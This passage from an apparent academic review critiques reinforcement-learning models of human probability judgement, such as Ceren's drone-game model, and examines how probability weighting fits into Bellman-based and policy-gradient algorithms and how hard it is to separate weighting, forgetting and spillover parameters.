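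Discounting also lowers the learned values. A certain win eight moves away has a value of only 0.9⁷ = 0.48, which rescales to 74%, but someone sure of winning would not say 74%. SARSA's curve raises this to 92%, which undoes much of the effect of the discount factor that Ceren fixed in advance. A refit that let the starting value and the discount factor vary would show whether the exponent stays above 1. Until then, the fitted exponents are poor evidence about how people treat probabilities, and no evidence that people weight them subproportionally.

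### What the spillover share measures

In the best-fitting model, the spillover share is 0.0004. When the hostile drone spots the player's drone, the penalty lowers the value of each neighbouring sector by 0.579 × 0.0004, or about 0.0002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too small a change for any player to express in her answers. Taken at face value, the best-fitting "local" pattern passes on almost none of the reward, which undermines the conclusion that people became wary of the surrounding area.

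The equation for neighbours complicates this, because it contains more than the shared reward. Even when ε is zero, it moves a neighbour's value towards γQ′, the discounted value of the next sector on the drone's path. Suppose an adjacent sector has a value of 0.6, so that the model predicts an answer of 95% there. The drone passes by without incident and moves on to a sector with a value of −0.2. As the equation is written, the neighbour's value becomes

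0.6 + 0.579 × (0.9 × (−0.2) − 0.6) = 0.15

and the predicted answer falls to 74%. Nothing has happened in the neighbouring sector, and the share is zero. At the end of a flight there is no next sector, so the same equation pulls a neighbour's value towards zero, from 0.6 to 0.25, whether the flight was won or lost.

A local pattern with a share of zero therefore still includes spillover, because events in one sector can change the estimate for another. Players may well have generalised between neighbouring sectors, and this part of the equation may have captured some of that, but ε doesn't measure it.

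The other learners' shares raise a different problem. For Q-learning the share, ε, is 0.809, so a sector where something happened gets 19% of the reward and each of its neighbours gets 81%. Roth and Erev's rule instead divides ε among the neighbours. The pattern that suited Q-learning best covers three time steps, so a sector with four adjacent sectors has twelve neighbours, which together would receive 12 × 0.809 = 9.7 times the original reward. This doesn't seem to describe someone who misattributes part of an outcome to nearby places.

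TD(0) has the most believable share, at 0.215, and its total error is less than 2% above SARSA's. Depending on the learner, the same data can therefore give an estimate of almost nothing, a fifth or four-fifths for how much players generalised.

### Where the 4% comes from

The behavioural factors reduced SARSA's error from 355.6 to 341.9, or about 4%. The table of spillover patterns lists the same two figures, 355.6 for no spillover and 341.9 for the local pattern, so a reader could easily conclude that spillover produced the gain.

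But for all four learners, the figures for no spillover are identical, to three decimal places, to those of the default models, which leave out probability weighting as well as spillover. The best figures in the same table are identical to those of the full behavioural models, which include weighting. The most likely explanation is that the row for no spillover leaves out weighting and the other rows include it. If so, the other rows add both biases at once, along with the side effect in the equation for neighbours, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

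Ceren's 2016 results for an earlier version of the model give a partial answer. They cover Q-learning with and without weighting, again from 43 participants and 20 flights. That version had the separate forgetting parameter φ, and its equation for neighbours left out the next sector's value.

| | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting parameter or spillover | 416.4 | 406.3 |
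| Forgetting parameter and spillover | 409.3 | 401.4 |

Weighting alone reduced the error by 2.4%, and forgetting and spillover together reduced it by 1.7%. All three together reduced it by 3.6%, slightly less than the sum, so the biases overlap a little in what they explain. This design is much better for the purpose, although it still doesn't separate forgetting from spillover. The gain from weighting could have come from a curve of either shape, including one with an exponent above 1.

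The choice of learner affected the error more than the biases did. Plain Q-learning had an error of 416.4 in 2016 and 379.5 in the dissertation, a difference of 37, while adding all the biases never reduced the error by more than about 25. In the dissertation, SARSA without biases also predicted people better than Q-learning with them.

A smaller problem is that Ceren chose the best of the five patterns by their errors in the test groups and then reported those same errors as the model's performance. Some patterns will do well by luck, so this makes the model look slightly better than it would on new players.

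### How good is an error of 342?

An error of 341.9 sounds impressive next to 891.2 for random guessing, but random guessing is very easy to beat. If the random model picks every number between 0 and 1 equally often, and a player's answer is y, the average squared error is

(0.5 − y)² + 1/12

The first term is the error of a model that always predicts 50%. Random guessing adds 1/12 to that error for each judgement because the guesses vary.

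The error from always saying 50% depends on the number of judgements. If players made five per flight on average, there were 43 × 20 × 5 = 4,300 judgements, and the error would be about 891 − 358 = 533. With six per flight, it would be about 461. Always saying 50% would then achieve between 65% and 78% of the behavioural SARSA model's advantage over random guessing. Always giving the players' average answer would do at least as well, and usually better.

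SARSA probably still beats any constant guess. A stricter test would compare it with a rule that starts at a fixed estimate and adds a few points with every move, as in Ceren's regression. That rule would capture the most obvious regularity in the data without learning from outcomes. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the learning part of the model contributes. The team was familiar with this kind of baseline, since the companion experiment compared the players with an uninformed guesser.

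Based on the same rough count of judgements, the behavioural SARSA model's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was between 26 and 28 percentage points per judgement, and the default model's was about half a point larger. With thousands of judgements, an improvement this small can be statistically significant.

### One learner for 43 people

Part of that large error must come from differences between people. The model uses the same learning rate, spillover share and exponent for everybody, and players never choose a move, so its predictions depend only on what happened to the drone. Two people who watched the same flights in the same order therefore get the same predictions. If one of them says 40% and the other 80%, the best the model can do is predict 60% for both.

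Fitting all players together is reasonable for predicting new players, and 20 flights give limited information about any one person. But the parameters are then hard to interpret as biases, because opposite errors can cancel out, as they did in the average slope of the ring-drawing task. Ceren also gives each parameter as one number without a margin of error, so it is unclear how much the values would change with a different set of players.

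The learning rate is also hard to interpret. Ceren reads SARSA's value of 0.579 as forgetting, because it leaves a weight of 0.421 for earlier experience. He also tried a learning rate that changed steadily over time, but it fitted worse. In this game, however, a high learning rate can reflect good judgement. The hostile drone's route is fixed, so if it starts from the same point each time, a given sector on the third move is either always safe or always fatal. One visit is enough to find out, so an ideal learner would use a learning rate of 1 for the move that ends a flight. By that standard, people with a rate of 0.579 learned too slowly from each outcome, and the rate doesn't show that they forgot earlier ones.

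### The late drop in confidence

Ceren points out a pattern that the model misses. On losing flights of five moves, people generally grew more confident until just before the end, then suddenly lost confidence, as if they had seen the collision coming. The model's average predictions stayed nearly flat. On losing flights of three moves, the model's predictions started too high and fell steeply, while people started low and became only slightly more pessimistic.

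A small calculation with SARSA's fitted values shows how one learner can make both mistakes. Suppose a path of three moves always ends in a spotting. If we leave out the neighbours and all other flights, the model predicts these answers:

| Earlier losses on this path | First judgement | Second judgement | Third judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| One | 62% | 62% | 8% |
| Two | 62% | 33% | 0.2% |
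| Three | 48% | 10% | 0% |

On a path that has never ended in a loss, the predictions are flat because the learner has no reason to expect one. After one or two losses, the learner has lowered its predictions for the later sectors but not for the first, so the predictions start high and then drop sharply. The first judgement doesn't fall until the third loss.

Ceren attributes the flat predictions mainly to a lack of data, since each participant saw only one flight that ended in a loss after five moves. That explains why the learner had no warning. But the players had seen no more of these flights, and their confidence still dropped, so they must have been using information that the model lacks. They knew where the hostile drone started and that it flew in a loop, and they could see the rest of their own path. A player who remembered two or three places where the drone had caught her could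 work out roughly where it would be next.

The model does not represent the hostile drone's movements. It stores only how well things have turned out from each sector at each time step, so no setting of its learning rate, spillover share or exponent would let it predict that two paths will meet. The timing of the drop in players' estimates also suggests that they looked only a move or two ahead. The whole path was on the screen from the beginning, so looking further ahead would have lowered their estimates sooner.

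## Probability weighting inside algorithms that plan over many steps

Ceren's model of the drone game applies Prelec's curve only when it converts the learner's estimate into a predicted answer, so the curve doesn't distort the learned values. If people act on weighted probabilities as well as reporting them, a modeller has to put the curve inside the learning algorithm, where it could go in more than one place.

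### Where the curve can go

Suppose a hiker has to cross eight rope bridges to reach a $100 prize, and each crossing succeeds 90% of the time. Her chance of reaching it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table shows the results of applying Prelec's function, with an exponent of 0.65, at three different places in the calculation, assuming she values money linearly.

| What the curve weights | Calculation | Result |
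|---|---|---|
| The reported judgement | w(0.43) | She says 41% |
| Each step | w(0.9)⁸ = 0.793⁸ | She values the route at $16 |
| The total reward | w(0.43) × $100 | She values the route at $41 |

These model three different people. The first hiker reports a figure slightly below the true 43% but acts on the 43%, so she would refuse $42 to stay at home. The second is pessimistic about each bridge separately and would swap the route for a single bridge with an 8% chance of success. The third treats the whole route as one gamble and would accept the $42.

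There are other options. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) keeps ordinary Q-learning for estimating payoffs and applies prospect theory only when the agent chooses. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) does without a weighting function and instead passes each prediction error through a curve before the update, which distorts probabilities indirectly. Suppose a learner raises the size of every error to the power 1.54 and keeps its sign, so that big surprises count for more. For an event with a 10% chance, her estimate V settles where the upward and downward pushes balance:

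0.1 × (1 − V)^1.54 = 0.9 × V^1.54

The solution is 19%, and for a 90% chance it is 81%. In log odds, the solutions fall on a straight line with a slope of 0.65, which is the pattern Khaw and colleagues' equation gives for a conservative judge.

### Why weighting each step gives a lower value

Setting p = 1 in the definition of subproportionality, w(p)w(sq) > w(q)w(sp), gives

w(sq) > w(s)w(q)

If the weighting function is subproportional, weighting two successive steps one at a time always gives a lower value than weighting them as a whole, and each further step widens the gap.

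For Prelec's function with exponent a, the stepwise value of a route with n equal steps is the whole-path weight raised to the power n^(1−a). With eight steps and an exponent of 0.65, that power is 2.07, so a whole-path weight of 0.41 gives a stepwise value of 0.16.

The formula also shows that the result depends on how many steps the modeller divides the journey into. The overall chance of success is 43% throughout the next table.

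| Number of steps | Chance of success per step | Whole path weighted | Each step weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 97% | 0.41 | 0.05 |

As the steps get shorter, the stepwise value falls towards zero. Redrawing a map on a finer grid would make the model of the same person far more pessimistic, so an exponent fitted with one step size can't be used with another. With an exponent above 1, the stepwise value is instead higher than the weight given to the whole path. For example, the exponent of 2.045 that Ceren fitted for SARSA gives a stepwise value of 0.92 and a whole-path weight of 0.49.

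### Only power functions close the gap

To make the two calculations agree, a curve needs w(sq) = w(s)w(q) for every s and q. Write t for −ln p and h(t) for −ln w(p), as in the derivation of Prelec's function. Multiplying probabilities adds their values of t, so the requirement becomes

h(t + u) = h(t) + h(u)

The only continuous, increasing functions that satisfy this are straight lines through zero, h(t) = bt. Converting h back to w gives the power function w(p) = p^b. In Prelec's family, these are the curves with an exponent of exactly 1, which produce no common-ratio effect. *Comment on Prelec's (1998) "The Probability Weighting Function"* describes the power function as the "rational" special case. No single curve can therefore produce both the common-ratio effect and agreement between the two calculations.

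Even a power function makes working backwards agree with weighting the overall chance only on routes like the hiker's, where each step either ends in failure or leads to one next place. Suppose w(p) = p², and a path forks at random, half the time to a place where success is certain and half the time to a place where its chance is 50%. The overall chance of success is 75%, which has a weight of 0.56. Working backwards instead gives the two places values of 1 and 0.25, which cumulative prospect theory combines into 0.25 + 0.75 × w(0.5) = 0.44.

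### What happens to the Bellman equation

Temporal-difference learning, SARSA and Q-learning all rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

This equation fails when the weighting applies to the probability of the whole path. With one bridge left to cross, the hiker gives the prize a weight of w(0.9) = 0.79. With two bridges left, the weight should be w(0.81) = 0.70, but a recursion that multiplies the next state's weight by w(0.9) gives 0.63. The current state's weighted value can't be calculated from the next state's weighted value alone.

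If there is only one prize, the modeller can run the ordinary recursion on plain probabilities and apply the weighting function w at the end. Because w is increasing, the route with the highest chance of success also has the highest weight, so the weighting never changes which route is best. With several possible prizes or costs, the weighting can change the best route, and the modeller needs the probability of every possible total, because the weight of each total depends on the chance of doing at least as well.

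The best policy may also have to include deliberate randomness. Suppose someone with the same curve can take $18 for sure or a 10% chance of $100, which she values at $17.91. If she lets a coin decide, she has a 55% chance of at least $18 and a 5% chance of $100, which she values at

18 × w(0.55) + 82 × w(0.05) = $19.46

The coin is worth more than either option because it gives her a small chance of a large prize, and she overweights that chance. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this need for randomness to probability weighting, since a curved value function alone doesn't create it. They also prove that the best policy can depend on just the current state, the time and the reward collected so far, rather than the full history of the journey.

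### Changing plans midway

Whole-path weighting also makes plans unstable. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of reaching a junction, where she can take 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. At the start, her options are therefore a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. With the same curve and Tversky and Kahneman's value function, she plans to gamble on the 4,000. But if she reaches the junction, she takes the 3,000 because it is now certain. Her two choices match the majority answers to two separate problems that Kahneman and Tversky posed.

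*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) calls a problem time-consistent if the original plan is still optimal when the problem is solved again after some outcomes are known. Stepwise weighting has this property. In the example, it multiplies the value of both options by w(0.25) at the start, so the sure 3,000 is better both before and after the junction. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives time consistency as a main reason for applying a risk measure one stage at a time. But a person who weights stepwise does not show the common-ratio effect on this journey, even though her weighting curve is subproportional.

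A modeller who keeps whole-path weighting has to decide how much the person being modelled knows about her own inconsistency, because the same weighting curve predicts different behaviour in each case. She might replan at every junction without noticing that her plans keep changing. She might foresee the changes and choose only among plans she will carry out, or she might find a way to commit herself to a plan in advance.

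### Estimating the value of a whole path from samples

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to combine the two fields. They kept whole-path weighting, gave up the Bellman equation and estimated a policy's value from complete runs.

1. Run the policy n times and sort the runs by total reward.
2. Give the best run a weight of w(1/n), the second best w(2/n) − w(1/n), and so on down the list. With ten runs and the hiker's curve, the best gets 0.18, the fifth best 0.07 and the worst 0.21, where an ordinary average would give each 0.10. (This assumes that all totals are gains. Losses get their weights from the other end of the list.)
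3. Multiply each run's value by its weight and add up.

To improve the policy, the algorithm nudges all of the policy's parameters up or down at random, estimates the value after that nudge and after the opposite one, and moves the parameters towards the better of the two. Under smoothness conditions, the parameters converge to points where the slope of the value is zero, which need not give the best policy overall. The number of runs per comparison has to keep growing because estimates from few runs are biased.

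The curve's slope determines how many runs the estimate needs. If the slope has an upper limit, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs, as for an ordinary average. Tversky and Kahneman's function has an infinite slope at zero, where it behaves like p^0.61 for gains, and this raises the bound to about 1/ε^3.3. Ten times the accuracy then takes up to 1,900 times as many runs, instead of 100. Prelec's function rises from zero faster than any power of p, so neither bound applies. A third result covers it when totals can take only a few values, but the number of runs still depends on the curve's steepness at the actual probabilities.

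A 1% chance of $1,000 illustrates the problem. The hiker's curve gives it a weight of 0.067, so it is worth $67. In a batch of 50 runs, there is a 61% chance that the prize never appears, which makes the estimate $0. If it appears once, the estimate is $88. Over many such batches, the estimates average only $38. An ordinary average of the payoffs would be just as noisy relative to its size, but its expected value would be correct. A modeller can't remove the curve's steep slope near zero without changing the psychology being modelled, because the slope represents the special importance the person gives to the step from impossible to barely possible.

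Prashanth and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic lights, counting delays as gains or losses relative to lights on a fixed timer. The policy trained on prospect theory got a better prospect-theory score than the policies trained on expected utility and on average delay, which shows that the optimiser works. No drivers rated the delays, so the test doesn't tell us whether people would prefer the result.

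### Algorithms that weight each step

Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) instead kept the recursion in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*. Their CPT-SARSA algorithm applies cumulative prospect theory at every step to the immediate cost plus the discounted value of the next state. It minimises this nested quantity, which differs from the weighted total cost. Keeping the recursion lets them prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

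The proof for CPT-SARSA assumes a weighting function with a bounded slope, but the simulations use Tversky and Kahneman's function, whose slope is unbounded. CPT-SARSA also needs many samples for each update. Ordinary SARSA updates after seeing one next state, but a single next state gives no probabilities to weight, so CPT-SARSA first tries the same action from the same state many times. This is easy in a simulator, but a person wouldn't normally get that much experience. The proof covers the long run and doesn't establish how many samples are enough.

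In a grid with four obstacles, the trained CPT-SARSA agent hit the obstacle with the lowest penalty an average of 0.01 times per journey, while a Q-learning agent hit it 29.8 times. Ramasubramanian and colleagues consider the CPT-SARSA agent's cautious behaviour closer to that of a human user, but they had no human data. The comparison is also doubtful because the Q-learning agent had probably not finished learning. Each hit carried a penalty of 10 and an ordinary move a penalty of 1, so an agent that had learned to minimise its expected total penalty would be unlikely to hit the obstacle 30 times per journey.

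Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, distort the value of the future instead of its probability. Their learner passes her estimate for the next state through an S-shaped curve u, which exaggerates values above a reference point and shrinks those below it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γu(Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)]

(The full version adds noise to the estimate before distorting it.) The method needs only one next state per update, and Borkar and Chandak prove that the estimates converge. But there can be several limits, and the starting estimates can determine which one the learner reaches. For example, take a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9 and the made-up curve u(x) = 10x³/(x³ + 125). The true value is 10. A learner who starts below about 3.9 ends at 1.1, and one who starts higher ends at 8.5. Two people with the same bias and the same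 experience could therefore disagree permanently because one started with a lower estimate. This is interesting as a model of people, but it isn't a model of probability weighting.

### Policy gradients

Lepel and Barakat return to the weighted total reward with a more efficient search. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy and makes the actions from each run more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. They show that prospect theory requires one change, which is to replace the run's total reward R with an adjusted score. If all rewards are gains and value equals money, the score is

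φ(R) = ∫₀ᴿ w′(chance of a total above z) dz

Here w′ is the slope of the weighting curve. φ weights each extra dollar by the slope at the probability of getting more than that amount. The curve is steep near zero, so dollars that only a very lucky run would earn get a large weight. If w(p) = p, the slope is 1 everywhere and φ(R) = R.

Prashanth and colleagues' search estimates the effect of every parameter from overall scores, so the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With Lepel and Barakat's method, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The method is again guaranteed to reach a point where the slope of the value is close to zero. Getting within ε of such a point takes about 1/ε⁴ runs in total, so halving ε multiplies the number of runs by 16.

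Related methods distort probabilities but have no reference point and do not treat gains and losses separately. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) proves convergence to an approximate stationary point for one such family. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) also uses the curvature of the objective, and Lepel and Barakat report that the method needs about 1/ε³ runs.

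The infinite slope does more damage here than in the estimator, because w′ appears in the formula itself. Lepel and Barakat's guarantees exclude Prelec's function in its original form. Their solution is to cut off a small piece at each end of the curve and stretch the rest to run from 0 to 1. This sounds harmless, but the ends are where the curve does most of its work on rare events:

| Piece cut off at each end | Weight of a 1% chance |
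|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 2.3% |

Anyone who fits the trimmed curve to people should therefore treat the size of the cut as part of the psychological model.

In one of Lepel and Barakat's simulations, the agent prefers a sure gain of 2 to a 50% chance of gaining 5, but prefers a 50% chance of losing 5 to a sure loss of 2. People often show this reversal too. However, the simulation's curved value function (with an exponent of 0.6) produces both choices even with undistorted probabilities, so the result isn't evidence that probability weighting matters.

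### Which version matches people

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* fitted its algorithm to people's choices in a sequential investment task, but that algorithm has no weighting function, so the fit doesn't show whether people weight probabilities over the whole path or at each step. Prashanth, Ramasubramanian, Borkar, Lepel and their co-authors tested their algorithms in simulations. The evidence about people therefore comes mainly from experiments on gambles with several stages, where some results favour weighting the whole path and others favour weighting each step.

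Lecture notes from the University of Warwick (2016) discuss a two-stage problem by Tversky and Kahneman, similar to the junction example. People must choose before the first stage, which they can't influence. Most answer as if only the second stage existed and take the sure money, but they answer a mathematically equivalent one-stage problem differently. Whole-path weighting predicts the same answer to both versions, while stepwise weighting predicts what people did, because the first stage is shared by both options and cancels out.

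Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, broke the common-ratio effect down into four principles of dynamic choice and tested them with real money. They found violations of timing independence, the principle that two problems that differ only in when uncertainty is resolved should get the same answer. Stepwise weighting satisfies this principle in the junction example, so the result counts against using stepwise weighting as a complete account.

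The models also disagree about whether people treat a two-stage gamble as equal to a single gamble with the product of the two chances. Whole-path weighting requires this, and stepwise weighting with a subproportional curve rules it out. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016), in *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, found mixed evidence. They did find support for a weaker condition, which says that a person who finds two stages with chances p and q as good as a single chance r should still be indifferent when all three are squared. But this condition can't separate the two models, because it holds both for people who multiply the chances and for people who apply Prelec's curve stage by stage. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports that violations of the multiplication rule depend on how large the probabilities are, so a modeller may need different rules for likely and unlikely events.

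The strongest evidence for whole-path planning comes from people who gamble repeatedly. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared people's plans with what they then did. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but they took their gains early and chased their losses. More of them accepted the risk when they could commit to the plan. The 2020 draft used a brokerage dataset of 190,000 observations and two experiments with 940 people. According to the draft, people also accept fair or even unfavourable gambles as part of a sequence, while refusing favourable ones offered alone.

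Whole-path weighting can reproduce all of this. *Who Are I* (2021), a survey of time inconsistency, describes a gambler who keeps playing because she overweights an unlikely big win. Suppose she can bet $10 on up to five fair coin tosses and plans to stop at the first loss. She weights probabilities using the same curve as the hiker, for both gains and losses, and counts a dollar lost 1.5 times as much as a dollar won.

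| Situation | Value of stopping or refusing | Value of playing |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a single toss | $0 | −$2.27 |
| Offered five tosses, with the plan | $0 | $1.64 |
| After losing the first toss | −$15.00 | −$13.64 for one more |
| After winning four tosses | $40.00 | $39.09 for the last |

She refuses the single toss but accepts the sequence, because the plan limits her loss to $10 and leaves a small chance of winning $50. Then she breaks the plan by playing on after a loss and by stopping before the last toss when she is ahead. With those two changes, the game is worth −$0.93 to her at the start. If she foresaw them, she would refuse to play unless she could commit to the original plan. A learner that evaluated each toss separately would never start, even if it could commit to the plan.

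Probability weighting isn't the only possible cause of such behaviour. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) describes ordinary Q-learning agents in tasks where one bad outcome ends the task. The agents developed an S-shaped value curve, a stronger response to losses than to gains, and a region where they took desperate gambles, all without distorting probabilities.

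People may well ignore a first stage they can't influence but think about the whole sequence when planning their own bets. That would reconcile the two-stage problem with the gamblers' behaviour, but it is only a guess. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses cumulative prospect theory to infer what people want from their choices between robot actions, and calls this use of the theory underexplored.

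A direct test would offer people the same 43% chance of a prize split into one, eight and thirty-two steps, tell them the overall chance each time, and ask them to price the offer. Under whole-path weighting, the price should stay the same. Under stepwise weighting with an exponent of 0.65, it should fall by almost nine-tenths from one step to thirty-two.

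## Separating the biases from one another, from noise and from goals

A modeller who builds weighting, forgetting and spillover into one algorithm can estimate a parameter for each. These estimates can be wrong even when the algorithm predicts people's answers well, because different combinations of parameters can produce almost the same answers.

Ida and Max are two invented learners who both start at 50% and update their estimates with the delta rule. Ida has a learning rate of 0.3 and reports her estimate as it is. Max has a learning rate of 0.5, and he reports his estimate after it has been transformed by Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.65. The table shows the chance of success each learner states after every trial in a run of five successes followed by a failure.

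| After | Ida | Max |
|---|---|---|
| First success | 65% | 64% |
| Second success | 76% | 76% |
| Third success | 83% | 85% |
| Fourth success | 88% | 90% |
| Fifth success | 92% | 93% |
| Failure | 64% | 45% |

During the run of successes, their answers stay within two points of each other, although Max's are subproportional and Ida's aren't. Suppose Max's answers also contain random error with a standard deviation of five points. If the data stop after the fifth success, Ida's settings will fit his answers better than his own settings 37% of the time. If the data include the failure, that figure drops to 3%.

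Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, call a model "sloppy" if a change in one parameter can partly make up for a change in another. Enough data can still identify the right values. In a non-identifiable model, one change can fully make up for the other, so more data of the same kind won't help. Their example is a model in which people recall a word either because their memory of it is intact or because they can reconstruct it. A recall rate of 90% fits someone who has 90% of her memories intact and can't reconstruct the rest, but it fits equally well someone who has no intact memories and reconstructs 90% of the words.

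### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery is a check on how well a model's parameters can be estimated from people's answers. The modeller simulates answers from invented people with known parameters, then fits the model to those answers. If the fitted values don't match the known ones, values fitted to real people's answers are unreliable too.

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* tests how well fitting recovers the known parameters of simulated learners that use the delta rule with softmax. Each of the 1,000 learners made 1,000 choices between two slot machines, which paid out 20% and 80% of the time. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones as long as the inverse temperature was between 1 and 10. Above that range, learners pick the higher-valued machine almost every time, so raising the parameter further hardly changes their choices.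 Near zero, they choose almost at random, so it is hard to infer from their choices how they learn.

Few experiments collect 1,000 choices per person. Ceren's players watched 20 flights each. In Feher da Silva and colleagues' simulations, even 300 choices gave almost no information about one player's decay or displacement.

Recovery can also fail when the model leaves out a habit that the modeller isn't studying. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who favoured the machine on one side of the screen. A model without a parameter for this bias treated it as noise and recovered both the learning rate and the inverse temperature poorly. Adding the parameter greatly improved the recovery of both.

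One statistical remedy for sloppy models is to pull each person's estimates towards values that were common in an earlier study. Spektor and Kellen tested this with simulations based on 166 people who had made about 100 choices each. It did not reliably improve parameter recovery, even when it accounted for correlations between parameters, but small changes to the experiment clearly did. They also describe a participant in a gambling task, from work by Humphries and colleagues, whose choices had two equally good explanations. The participant either had a good memory and chose impulsively but consistently, or had a poor memory, chose inconsistently and focused on losses.

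Successful recovery is only a best case, because the simulated people really do follow the model. Real people may not.

### Utility against weighting

Some trade-offs are visible in the algebra before anyone runs a simulation. Suppose a person values x dollars at x^g and weights probabilities with the two-parameter Prelec function, w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a). The sure amount C that she finds as good as a chance p of x dollars satisfies C^g = w(p)x^g. Solving for C gives

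C = x·exp(−(b/g)(−ln p)^a)

Prices depend on the height of the weighting curve, b, and the exponent of the value function, g, only through their ratio. If both fall by 25%, the price stays the same for any prize and probability.

For example, with a = 0.65, a person with b = 1.2 and g = 1 gives a 50% chance a weight of only 39% and values money linearly. A second person, with b = 0.9 and g = 0.75, gives it a weight of 49%, which is almost correct, but values each extra dollar less than the last. Both would pay $39 for a 50% chance of $100. A gamble with two prizes distinguishes them. For a coin toss that pays either $100 or $50, the first person would pay $69 and the second $74.

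A modeller can estimate the curvature parameter a from these prices, because no change in b or g has the same effect on them. But if the modeller fixes b at 1, as Prelec's one-parameter function does, the estimate of g depends on that choice and does not measure the curvature of utility.

The direction in which a model adds up probabilities can also affect its estimates of utility. Cumulative prospect theory starts from the best outcome for gains and from the worst for losses. Babula and Park (2025), in *Parameter interactions in cumulative prospect theory in relation to probability weighting*, compared it with a version that always starts from the best outcome. In theory, a suitable weighting curve makes the two versions equivalent, so their utility estimates should agree. In an experiment with 70 people, the estimates agreed when the model used Prelec's two-parameter function. The one-parameter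 formula from 1992 was not flexible enough to make the two versions equivalent, so the utility parameters changed to compensate.

Estimates of loss aversion have the same problem. Babula and Park point out that in a study by Glöckner and Pachur, giving losses a separate probability-weighting parameter consistently lowered the estimate of how much more losses matter than gains. Part of what had looked like an aversion to losses could equally be a distortion of their probabilities.

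### Confusing models on purpose

Parameter recovery assumes that the modeller has the right model. To test whether the data can identify it, she can simulate people from several models, fit every model to each simulated person, and count how often model comparison selects the model that generated the data.

Wilson and Collins did this with five models of the slot-machine task. Someone who chose at random was always identified correctly, but someone who combined the delta rule with a habit of repeating choices was identified correctly only 30% of the time. The comparison penalises each extra parameter, so a simpler model often scores better when choices are noisy. If the five models are equally plausible beforehand and the random model scores best for a person, the probability that she chose at random is only 54%. The probability that the best-scoring model is correct rises to 97% when it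 is the most complex of the five.

A model can fit the data better than its competitors and still fail to reproduce the main pattern in people's choices. In an example by Palminteri and colleagues, a simulated learner chooses between two options, and the good one later becomes the bad one. A model that only repeats earlier choices fits this learner better than a model that switches after a loss, because the learner repeats many choices. But the repeating model ignores rewards, so it can't reproduce the learner's switch to the other option. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating the best-fitting model with its fitted parameters and comparing its behaviour with the real data.

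Leaving out one bias can also distort the estimate of another. Toyama, Katahira and Ohira (2019) show this in *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, using the choices of 29 students. In each of 253 trials, a student saw one of two pairs of rockets and chose one of the two rockets. In both pairs, one rocket always flew to the first of two aliens and the other to the second, and the aliens paid between 1 and 9 points. The students knew the routes, so they could use a payoff from one rocket to judge the rocket in the other pair that flew to the same alien. One of the fitted models has a parameter for the share of each update that also applies to that other rocket. The table gives the parameter's median estimates without decay and with decay of the values of unchosen options towards the midpoint of the scale.

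| Parameter | Model without decay | Model with decay |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Spillover share | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Inverse temperature | 4.06 | 7.71 |
| Tendency to repeat a choice | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Decay rate | none | 0.30 |

When the model leaves out decay, the students seem to let most of each update spill over and to prefer switching, but when it includes decay, they seem to let much less spill over and to prefer repeating their choices. A likely reason the preference reverses is that an option regains some value as the memory of a bad payoff fades, so people go back to it. A model without decay can fit these returns only as a preference for switching.

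The model with decay fitted far better, which is a good reason to trust its estimates more, but nobody knows the students' true parameters. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, used simulated learners, whose true parameters are known. They simulated two groups of 30 whose brains responded identically to prediction errors, but one group forgot at a rate of 0.4 and the other at 0.05. A model without forgetting made the fast forgetters' brains seem to respond less, by about one standard deviation. The difference disappeared when the model included forgetting. Here the error was in the estimated brain response and not in a learning parameter, so leaving a bias out of a model can distort estimates of quantities not directly related to that bias.

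### New people and new tasks

Ceren's tests on new players protect against overfitting, but they don't show that each parameter measures what it is named after. If failures were rare, Ida's settings would predict a new person like Max almost as well as Max's own settings would.

Predicting the same people in a different task is much harder. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the box task, they looked for coins in two boxes, and the good box changed without warning. In the memory task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always correct. The researchers chose the best-fitting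 model for each task separately. These are the average fitted values:

| Parameter | Butterfly task | Box task | Memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | 0 (fixed) | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Forgetting | 0.06 | not in the model | 0.19 |

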